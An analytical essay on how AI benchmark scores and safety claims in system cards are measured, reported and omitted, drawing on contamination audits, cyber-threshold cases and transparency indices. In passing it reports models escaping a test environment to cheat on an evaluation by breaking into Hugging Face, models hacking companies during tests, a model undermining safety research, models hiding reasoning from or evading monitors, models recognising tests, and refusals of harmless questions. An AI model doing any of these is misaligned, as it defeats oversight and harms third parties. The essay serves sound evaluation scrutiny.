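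Both calculations assume that the tries are independent. If Aldra always solved the same 80 percent of tasks and always failed the rest, both figures would be 80 percent. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases, and finding out where requires repeated tests.

Kelly and colleagues at Google ran such tests on 136 simple tasks, like counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and wrote three variations of each. Every model answered all 544 questions six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get a task right 16 times out of 16, with four tries at each of its four versions.

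The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, and every task had at least one version they could solve. But on average they got all 16 answers right on only 86 percent of tasks. That is still higher than the roughly 60 percent expected if each answer were independent, because their mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

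The choice of measure also changes how far apart two models look. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when the models had to be right every time. Some of that gap came from Claude refusing harmless questions, which the researchers counted as failures.

More reasoning improved consistency much more on some tasks than on others. On arithmetic and similar exercises, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score rose from 55.1 percent at low reasoning effort to 97.5 percent at high effort. On questions about pictures, it rose only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent. A language model classified nearly three quarters of all wrong answers as the result of misreading an image.

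These numbers don't measure how often a model will fail on ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of the models they used while writing the test had already gotten wrong. The comparison with people is also weaker than the title suggests. On the original version of the 136 tasks, people working without a calculator or other tools got 90.8 percent right, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. No person had to answer 16 times, so the study can't show that people are more consistent. It does show that a model can score 97 percent and still fail repeatedly on some tasks.

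### Questions the model has already seen

Even a fair test stops working once its answers are in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. This can happen without anyone cheating. SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI now labels "Flawed", contains 500 real programming problems from public software projects. The fixes are public too, and companies train models on huge amounts of public code.

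OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but stopped using it in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's older models had often failed. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

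OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three other models had memorized. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of a problem or its solution. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini output details of the task and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned an option that the tests required but the problem didn't, and correctly named the software release that had introduced it.

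OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, which makes it less likely that the company wanted to retire the benchmark because rivals were doing well on it. OpenAI picked the 138 audited problems because a model had struggled with them, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to all 500. The memory tests showed that models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points this added to their scores.

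The audit still helps readers judge later scores. It found flaws in 82 problems, and a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6 percent. Yet Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, published in June, reported 95.0 percent, according to Agentpedia. Fable must have passed at least 57 of the 82 on average. The solutions may have been in its training data, or it may have been good at guessing what the tests required. OpenAI accepts that some models might guess a missing function name. The same card reported 80.0 percent on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended instead, so readers could see how much the result depended on the choice of test.

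### How launch documents report scores

Launch posts usually leave out the information needed to judge how much of a score is luck. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for that model, opens with scores of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench. The opening doesn't include error bars or the number of tries the model had. Further down, the post is more helpful about speed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, it reports 72.6 percent at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes for OpenAI's own earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

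By November OpenAI was putting more emphasis on efficiency. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results with fewer output tokens, and the company compared its model with a competitor's on both score and cost. This comparison is easier for a buyer to use than a score alone, though a lead of 5.5 points still needs an error bar.

Anthropic's June launch post called Claude Fable 5 "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks", a phrase that doesn't specify the exceptions or who chose the tests. The system card reported the model's SWE-bench Verified score more carefully, as an average over five trials. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in individual runs, but not in which questions the benchmark contains.

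The November post for Claude Fable 5.2 begins with achievements instead of scores. Anthropic says the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. The introduction doesn't say how many problems or devices the model attempted, so readers can't judge from it how reliable the model is, because it could have solved two problems out of three or two out of three hundred.

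*Humanity's First Exam*, a paper by Google researchers, reports much more: the number of runs, the effort setting and a 95 percent error bar for each model. It also ranks OpenAI's models first and second. But it is a research paper about consistency, so it doesn't show how Google reports scores when it is selling a model.

### The case for best-effort scores

Companies have a good argument for publishing the best score they can get. Customers can rewrite their prompts, connect better tools, pay for more reasoning and try again when an answer is poor, so a score from a badly configured test would underestimate what a skilled customer could achieve. A company that published such a score would also look worse than rivals that had configured their tests more carefully. LMArena's operators made a similar argument for private testing. In a statement reported by The Decoder, they said it was a good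 thing if testing helped companies build models that suit millions of people.

The argument is strongest where customers can check the results. Anthropic says its new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form that a computer can verify. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter how many earlier versions failed, except for the cost. Similarly, a programmer with thorough tests can throw away nine bad answers and keep one good one.

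Most customers have no such check. An accountant who gets five different answers from Aldra can't pick the right one without doing the work herself, so the 99.97 percent chance that at least one is correct is of little use to her. She also can't choose among ten private variants, because the company sells only one. The most useful figure for her is how often the released model answers correctly on the first try, at a price she would pay, on questions the company didn't use to tune it.

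## What safety conclusions leave out

A customer wants to know how often a model gives the right answer on the first try. People judging whether the model is dangerous need to know the best it can do, because an attacker can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once. But even a well-measured score doesn't show that a model is safe. The company also has to explain why the score supports its conclusion, and companies often skip this step.

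### From a test to a decision

Suppose Aldra's maker writes in its system card that Aldra "does not pose a serious risk of cyberattacks". Seven links connect a test to that sentence and to what the company does next. One is elicitation, testers' effort to get the best performance a model can give.

| Link | What Aldra's maker should publish | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Who might do what, and how much damage it would cause | Whether the claim covers expert attackers as well as beginners, or Aldra acting on its own |
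| Representative test | Why success on the test would go with success in a real attack | Whether a low score means that Aldra is safe or that the test is irrelevant |
| Elicitation | The tools, number of attempts and computing budget | Whether Aldra could have done much better |
| Threshold fixed beforehand | The score that would have counted as dangerous, and when the company chose it | Whether the company moved the line after seeing the score |
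| Result | The score, with an error bar | How close Aldra came to the threshold |
| Reasoning | Why the results together support the conclusion | Which results mattered, and what would have changed the company's mind |
| Decision | Whether the company released, restricted or delayed the model | Whether the conclusion had any effect |

One missing step can greatly weaken a safety inference even if the other steps hold. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Aldra is dangerous, so that out of 1,000 models like it, 300 would be dangerous and 700 harmless. With good elicitation, 30 of the dangerous models and 630 of the harmless ones score below the threshold, so a low score cuts the chance that Aldra is dangerous to about 5 percent. With poor elicitation, perhaps 180 of the dangerous models also score low, and the same score cuts the chance only to about 22 percent. If the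 company doesn't describe its elicitation, the reader can't know which figure to use.

The threshold matters because a company can set it after seeing the score. If Aldra scores 62 and the company then sets the threshold at 70, it can truthfully report that Aldra scored below the threshold.

### Strong scores without an explanation

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported their tests for dangerous abilities. He found that the reports mostly didn't support the companies' claims of safety. The scores often looked high, and the companies usually didn't explain why a model with such scores would still be safe.

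OpenAI's models matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI said the models were close to its danger threshold but had not crossed it, and did not say what result would have crossed it. Google DeepMind published its model's scores on six multiple-choice biology tests but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

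Stein-Perlman also suspected that companies were underestimating their models. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same model. If the threshold for danger had been 0.4, the model would have crossed it in METR's testing but not in Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's score on another research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company allowed its model several attempts instead of one.

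Stein-Perlman admitted that he had cherry-picked his examples of poor elicitation, because the companies published too little for a systematic study. A badly supported conclusion can still be true. Other researchers raised a Meta model's score on one set of cyber tests from 5 to 100 percent, yet he still thought the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities. He objected that Meta's own tests could not have established this.

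### One cyber claim in late 2026

By autumn 2026, OpenAI no longer claimed that its best model was too weak to be dangerous. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its safety framework. It then argued that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the same Critical finding for both new models.

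Anthropic makes a similar argument. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it described them as having the strongest cyber abilities of any models it had released. In November it said that safeguards allowed it to offer Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone. Google makes its argument in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which applies the levels set in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

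The table compares, step by step, how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google argue that a model with strong hacking abilities is safe enough to release. The OpenAI column covers GPT-6 Astra, whose documents give the fullest account. The Anthropic column relies on the September card's summary, the November launch post and the November card's chapter order. The Google column relies on the headings of its report and framework. "Not compared" marks a step that can't be judged from summaries and headings alone.

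| Link | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Present: attackers using the model, and the model acting without permission | Present in outline: misuse in cybersecurity | Present in outline: a misuse level for cyber |
| Representative test | Present: benchmarks, expert-led trials on real software and an outside test | Partly present: names its benchmarks | Not compared |
| Elicitation | Present for the expert trials: tools, effort setting and number of helper agents | Not compared | Has its own section |
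| Threshold fixed beforehand | Partly present: written conditions, but no numbers | Unclear: the cyber chapter is separate from the one on the company's formal thresholds | Present: the framework is six months older than the report |
| Result | Present, with warnings about one score | Partly present: compares the models with earlier ones | Not compared |
| Reasoning | Partly present: no account of how the results were weighed | Not compared | Not compared |
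| Decision | Present: a delay, then release with limits on advanced cyber work | Present: Fable for everyone, Mythos for approved organisations | Present in outline: safeguards, monitoring and a trusted-access programme |

OpenAI has answered much of Stein-Perlman's criticism. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In its November card, OpenAI listed the tests that informed this judgement and the merely informative ones under separate headings, so readers can see which results mattered.

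OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's own experts reported that Astra had broken into a widely used browser and an operating system. It also says that Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though Astra did find serious new flaws in real products. OpenAI doesn't explain how many systems count as "many", or why its own trials outweighed Irregular's result. Here the vagueness worked against OpenAI's commercial interest, because the company chose the more alarming reading and delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

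One of Astra's most impressive cyber results is a score of 100 percent on a test called ExploitBench. OpenAI also warns in the card that Astra's training data may have included old flaws like those in the test, which would inflate the score. The company then tested Astra on 20 newer flaws, and it again did much better than its predecessor. This second result is more reliable because those flaws became public only after Astra's training data ended.

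Readers need more precision when a company concludes that a model fell short of a threshold. On a test of finding bugs in OpenAI's own research, Astra scored 78.05 percent, which matches 32 bugs out of 41. OpenAI described this as below its "indicative threshold" for a High ability to improve AI, but the accompanying text doesn't give the threshold. Readers therefore can't tell whether Astra missed it narrowly, as it would have if the threshold were 80 percent, or clearly, as it would have at 95. With only 41 bugs, the error bar on the score would also run from about 65 to 91 percent. In November, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High.

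Anthropic's November card has a similar gap. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next biology threshold, but asks what higher score would have counted as reaching it. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. The card also described persistent errors of judgement, which support Anthropic's conclusion. But because the card doesn't say what score would meet the threshold, readers can't tell whether an estimate of 20 days would have changed that conclusion.

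Vague cyber thresholds have an innocent explanation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that defenders keep fixing old flaws while new ones appear, so an ability that is advanced today may be routine later. The same abilities also help both attackers and defenders. The Forum is an industry body with an interest in flexible rules, but the difficulty is real. A company could address it by publishing a numerical threshold for the current year and dating each change.

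Google's documents have most of the right parts. The framework version that applied, 3.1, dates from 17 April, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*. The report's biology chapter moves from threat modelling through assessment to a section headed "Conclusion", which is close to the order a reader needs, but the headings don't show whether the argument is sound. The report also covers Argon, which Google soon surpassed. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a stronger model on 28 October, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities, and conclusions about Argon don't automatically apply to it.

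### When safety depends on the safeguards

Once a company accepts that a model has a dangerous ability, the case for releasing it depends on the safeguards. OpenAI published a good deal about these, but it described that part of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal report. The full report informed the release decision and contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold it, but it means outsiders see only part of the evidence. OpenAI also put no number on its conclusion that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

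Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. But OpenAI explains in the card that it built this fixed set of requests by having other models attack earlier versions of GPT, so the test favours a newer model.

Suppose two equally safe models each give in to 10 percent of requests, and their failures are uncorrelated. If a tester keeps only the requests that the older model gave in to, the older model scores zero and the newer one about 90 percent. OpenAI says earlier models' low scores are expected for this reason. Half the requests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. This helps show that Astra hadn't simply learned to resist one attacker, but it doesn't make the comparison with older models fair.

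OpenAI also ran a harder test in which an attacker could adapt and try again, and Astra passed only if it resisted every attempt. This is closer to what matters for safety, because a per-request refusal rate is a poor guide to whether a model will resist someone who makes hundreds of requests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute had turned off the cyber safeguards and warned that the results don't reflect the public product. Those results are strong evidence that the Critical label was right, but they can't show how much help an ordinary customer could get.

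A company may also revise its account after publication. Six days after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI recorded the change in a public log, but many people would have read the card on launch day, before the change.

### The Simula analysis

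*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, examines the whole June card and compares it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed the documents and didn't test the models. When they published, Anthropic had withdrawn both models because of a US government order, but the models have since returned.

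Simula's strongest criticism is of how Anthropic presented bad news about Mythos 5. The UK institute had found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test it. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in other material and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic included all this in the card, but Simula's researchers thought it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and considered this the clearest case of the company presenting the model as better than the evidence showed.

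Simula's article doesn't include the rates behind "seven times". If older models compromised one task in a thousand, Mythos 5 would compromise seven in a thousand. If they compromised one in ten, it would compromise seven in ten. Still, a sevenfold increase in working against safety research is worth mentioning near the top of a card, even if the behaviour is rare.

Simula also found that the card overstated how far outsiders could verify its results. Some of the best benchmark scores depended on Anthropic's internal methods, on large computing budgets or on settings that customers couldn't use. Anthropic had also stopped disclosing some details of contaminated training data.

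The researchers also objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without telling the user, although Anthropic had announced it in the card. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the safeguard was meant to keep the model from helping with a narrow set of tasks in advanced AI development. After a strong public reaction, Anthropic changed the safeguard within 48 hours so that users would always see when the system had moved them to an older model. The change addressed users' complaints but not Simula's criticism of how the card presented the declines in safety.

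Simula found declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 similar to those in Anthropic's, and similar problems with reproducing results across the industry. It also judged that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about contamination and about how its models compared with competitors', although Anthropic had cut back on what it disclosed about contamination. A reader who counted only the criticisms would miss this comparison and might conclude that Anthropic was less open than its rivals.

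### Models that stay inside the company

A company usually publishes a system card when it releases a model, but it may have used the model internally for months by then, and it may never release some of the models its staff use. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic's staff widely used Mythos during the later stages of its development. The model could already affect the company's code, its research and the training of later models at that point, but no system card was public yet.

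In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for that test. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during its own testing, also without the monitoring used for public versions. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said these incidents suggested that companies' published tests may not represent how they use their models.

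Evaluators sometimes have good reason to turn safeguards off in a test, because they can't measure the full extent of a dangerous ability if the model refuses to use it. But the company then needs other protections around the test, and readers won't learn about them from a release document that describes only the safeguards for customers. OpenAI's production safeguards weren't in use where the Hugging Face break-in happened. The company later said that, judging by tests it ran after the break-in, those safeguards would have prevented it.

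In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber tests. Those incidents, which happened inside the companies, revealed something the earlier estimate had missed.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish facts about the models they use internally, including public models that staff use for sensitive work such as training new ones. A company would say roughly how many employees have access, how long the models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether it had tried to make the models fool their monitors. They also suggest that companies publish new scores on two benchmarks of AI research and coding with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

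OpenAI has moved some way towards this. The Astra card's section on internal deployment describes encrypting the model, monitoring all its work with tools and requiring alignment tests before wider use by staff. OpenAI also paused work that didn't meet the new rules. The section leaves out how many people used Astra, how long it worked unsupervised and how often a monitor stopped it, so readers can't judge how well the protections worked. Because the section is part of a release document, readers also get this information only when the company releases something.

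### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Safety scores can also mislead by improving for the wrong reason. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues examined whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general ability. For each of dozens of language models, they combined scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single ability score. They then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with these ability scores.

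Scores on some safety benchmarks, including a well-known test of truthfulness, very closely followed models' general ability. A company could train a larger model, change nothing about its approach to safety and still report progress on such a test. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing. Scores on other benchmarks, such as those for bias, didn't rise with ability in the same way, and more capable models looked less safe on a test of hazardous knowledge.

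A reader with enough scores can correct for the effect. Suppose that, across earlier models, each extra point of general ability went with 0.8 points on an honesty test. Aldra's new version gains 10 points in ability and 9 in honesty. That pattern predicts an honesty gain of 8, so only one point is left to attribute to new safety work, and that could easily be chance.

The predicted 8 points may still be worth having, because a model that knows more medicine will tell patients fewer falsehoods. But greater ability also makes a model more useful to criminals and more dangerous if it pursues the wrong aims, so the gain in honesty isn't evidence that overall risk has fallen.

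The models Ren and colleagues studied are now very old, and the correlations may have changed. Recent cards include several safety measures that don't rise with ability. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. The more capable GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests, and OpenAI also found it less resistant to requests designed to trick it. By publishing these results, OpenAI made it harder for readers to mistake a more capable model for a safer one.

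Models have become better at recognising tests, which is a newer way that ability can inflate safety scores. Suppose Aldra misbehaves in 10 percent of ordinary situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 percent of tests, it will misbehave in 8 percent of all tests. If the next version recognises 80 percent, the measured rate falls to 2 percent, although its behaviour outside tests is the same. OpenAI acknowledged that awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results can show, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

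### Evidence before verification

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks problems like these make it too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims. She is concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI, and argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A company may report good scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to do well on the tests. Because progress is rapid, a conclusion about today's models also may not hold for models a few months later.

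An auditor would have little to verify, because such claims are vague and no company's claims cover all the important questions. Cotra concludes that companies and outside investigators should first produce much more evidence about what the models do and how well the protections work. Investigators would act more like scientists than like auditors with a checklist. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for ways to test them, and then publish their verdict with as much of the evidence as they could.

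She expects this to help companies learn from one another, since law and rivalry make it hard for them to exchange details privately. It would also let scientists who don't profit from faster development take part, and it would expose weak evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was thorough or the evaluator was too friendly with the company.

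Cotra's argument applies less well to cyber ability, where tests have clearer outcomes because an attack on a computer system either works or fails. OpenAI's definition of Critical, though vague, is precise enough for Irregular's results to count against it. Companies could make their claims about cyber ability more exact without waiting for a new science.

Publishing more evidence doesn't prevent selection. A company could release a thousand pages about the experiments that went well and, without a threshold set beforehand, interpret the other results as it liked. Cotra's proposal partly addresses this by having outsiders choose some of the questions, but they would still depend on companies for access and have to negotiate redactions.

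Cotra's own example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR published its methods but not its code or the prompts it gave to the AI tools that helped with the analysis. Readers therefore can't rerun the analysis, though a careful reader of the report can still dispute its conclusions. Cotra believes that such a reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can.

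## Measuring what companies omit

A company can publish hundreds of pages and still leave out the result that matters most. To detect this, a researcher needs a list of what the company should publish, ideally written before she opens its documents. She marks each item as published or missing, then adds up the published items, giving more weight to the important ones. Without a list, she is likely to grade the company on the subjects it chose to cover.

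Anyone measuring omissions also needs a rule for empty entries. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) write "None found" when they find no public information, "None" when they have confirmed that a feature doesn't exist, and "Not applicable" when the question makes no sense for that product. Only "None found" marks a possible omission. In their database of test results, Reuel and colleagues leave a score blank if the developer didn't publish it, rather than estimate it.

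### The greenwashing measure

The idea of weighting omissions by importance comes from research on pollution. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied a form of greenwashing in which companies publish their milder environmental impacts and so look more open than they are. An earlier draft by Marquis and Toffel illustrates their measure with a railroad that produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81 percent. Those 22 cause only 51 percent of the railroad's environmental damage. The measure is the first share minus the second, which here is 0.30.

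A positive gap means that a company has reported its less harmful pollution and left out the more harmful. The gap is negative if the company reports only a few items but those cause most of the damage.

The weights came from Trucost, a research firm. It estimated each company's emissions, mainly from the company's revenue in each industry, and multiplied them by the cost of the damage to society. A company therefore couldn't lower the weight of a pollutant by not reporting it. But a company much cleaner than others in its industry might appear to be hiding damage it never caused.

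The sample covered 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. Heavier polluters had lower gaps, although simple disclosure theory suggests that the worst performers have the most to hide. A company one standard deviation worse than average on pollution had a gap about 0.1 lower, nearly half the typical spread between companies. Marquis and Toffel think this is because campaigners and journalists watch heavy polluters closely, so misleading people is riskier for them. The pattern was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per person and in those with stronger civil rights, which fits that explanation. But neither factor had a detectable effect on companies in general.

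Another explanation is that some industries do most of their damage through a single pollutant. A cement maker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions has a small gap, however much else it leaves out. The researchers allowed for differences between broad industries, so this probably doesn't fully explain the result.

The average gap was −0.106 for companies listed on a foreign stock exchange and −0.051 for the others. Marquis and Toffel say that companies without a foreign listing engaged in nearly twice as much selective disclosure. But both averages are below zero, so both groups on average published a larger share of their damage than of their pollutants, which is not greenwashing by this measure, though some individual companies were greenwashing.

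### Eight items out of ten

The same calculation works for AI companies. Suppose a researcher lists ten items that the makers of Aldra and an invented rival, Corvin, should publish, and assigns each item a weight so that the weights add up to 100.

| Item | Weight | Aldra | Corvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Price | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Languages supported | 5 | Yes | Yes |
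| Rules for users | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| End date of training data | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Labelling of AI-made images | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Number of users | 5 | Yes | No |
| Energy used in training | 5 | Yes | No |
| Dangerous abilities with safeguards off | 30 | No | Yes |
| How often attackers defeat the safeguards | 30 | No | Yes |
| **Share of items published** | | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Share of weight published** | | **40%** | **90%** |
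| **Gap** | | **0.40** | **−0.10** |

A simple count can't separate the two companies, but Aldra's maker has left out the two results that someone worried about safety most needs.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If the researcher cared more about the climate, she might give energy use a weight of 30 and successful attacks a weight of 5. The two companies would then tie, each having published 65 percent of the weight. Trucost could base its weights on published estimates of the damage done by each tonne of a pollutant. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a missing safety test, so a researcher who weights AI disclosures should publish her weights and show how the ranking changes under other reasonable ones.

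The gap alone can mislead, because it is zero both for a company that publishes everything and for one that publishes nothing. Readers also need to know the share of items published.

### Counts of missing information

Staufer and colleagues examined 30 AI agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, as they stood at the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, such as its price and emergency stop, or 1,350 fields in all. They relied on public information and didn't test the agents. A second person reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four agents.

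The University of Cambridge's February 2026 announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives the number of empty fields as 198, or 15 percent. A version of the paper gives 227, or 17 percent. Either overall figure could obscure how much companies omit about safety. In the paper's count, 135 of the 240 safety fields were empty, or 56 percent, compared with about 8 percent of the other fields. If safety made up half the total weight, the share published would fall from 83 to 68 percent.

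Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, though one of the paper's case studies mentions only two. The researchers counted only information about the agent itself, so a company could have tested the underlying model thoroughly and still have empty fields. Leon Staufer, who led the project, argues that testing the model doesn't cover most of the risk, because important behaviour also comes from the agent's planning, memory and tools. A small firm that builds an agent on Claude might still reasonably think that Anthropic's tests are enough to cover most of it.

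In its announcement, the University of Cambridge contrasts this lack of safety information with plentiful data on what agents can do. The contrast is weaker in the paper's own numbers, since companies had published benchmark scores for nine of the 30 agents and internal safety results for five.

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, counted safety results for every model that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says that 31 of the 857 releases had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, which leaves 13 with some disclosure but no matching result.

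The companies may have tested many of these models privately. The count also gives a minor variant as much weight as a flagship model. If a company published a full safety report for its main model and then released nine smaller versions without one, it would score 10 percent, even if nearly all its customers used the main model. The period starts in 2021, before system cards with safety results were common anywhere. Counting American releases over the same years by the same rules would show how unusual the Chinese companies are.

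Published claims may also lack supporting evidence. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford testing project. On a three-point scale, 38.1 percent of the claims were well supported and 20.1 percent were unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26.3 percent were well supported and 28.1 percent were unsubstantiated.

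The error bar on the overall figure runs from 33.5 to 42.8 percent, almost exactly what the standard-error formula gives for 412 independent claims. But the claims came from only 92 documents, and a careless writer may leave every claim in a document unsupported, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Some of the documents came from HELM, so the percentages don't describe only companies' own claims.

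### Scoring whole companies

The best-known index of openness in AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by university researchers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items about how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. No company disclosed enough about the overlap between its training data and its test questions for readers to judge the risk of contamination.

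The average had been 58 the year before, but some of the fall probably comes from a harder test. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers added new items and raised the standard for several old ones. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions this change when it reports the fall, including Meta's drop from 60 to 31. The researchers could separate the effect of the harder test from any real decline in disclosure by scoring the same year's documents against both the old and new lists of items. There is some direct evidence of a real decline. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

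The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on what they do, including safety incidents and military work, as well as what they publish. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June and organised under 37 headings. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

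The experts chose their own weights, and the institute published only the average of their grades, so readers can't tell whether they agreed about Anthropic or ranged from A to F. If the scores for a company had a standard deviation of one letter grade, or one point, the average of seven scores would have a standard error of 0.38 points. That equals Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (2.66 against 2.28), although a comparison is more reliable when the same people grade both companies. The section on information sharing also counts whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, even though a company could refuse to sign the statement and still publish everything a reader needs.

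Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, took a narrower subject, the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and scored them on 65 weighted criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also graded more openly, publishing their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

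The standard behind these low scores comes from industries with decades of practice, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median. Comparing companies also helps in judging innocent explanations for an omission. If no company publishes an item, it may be too sensitive or too hard to measure. Those explanations are less plausible when a close competitor publishes the item without apparent harm.

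Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* judges how 13 organisations report what happens after a model's release. The nonprofit reviewed more than 150 documents and rated progress in words instead of scores. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI, but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The pattern of publishing usage figures without quality figures therefore extends across the industry. The ratings are rough, however. The report rates the less advanced organisations' progress on usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

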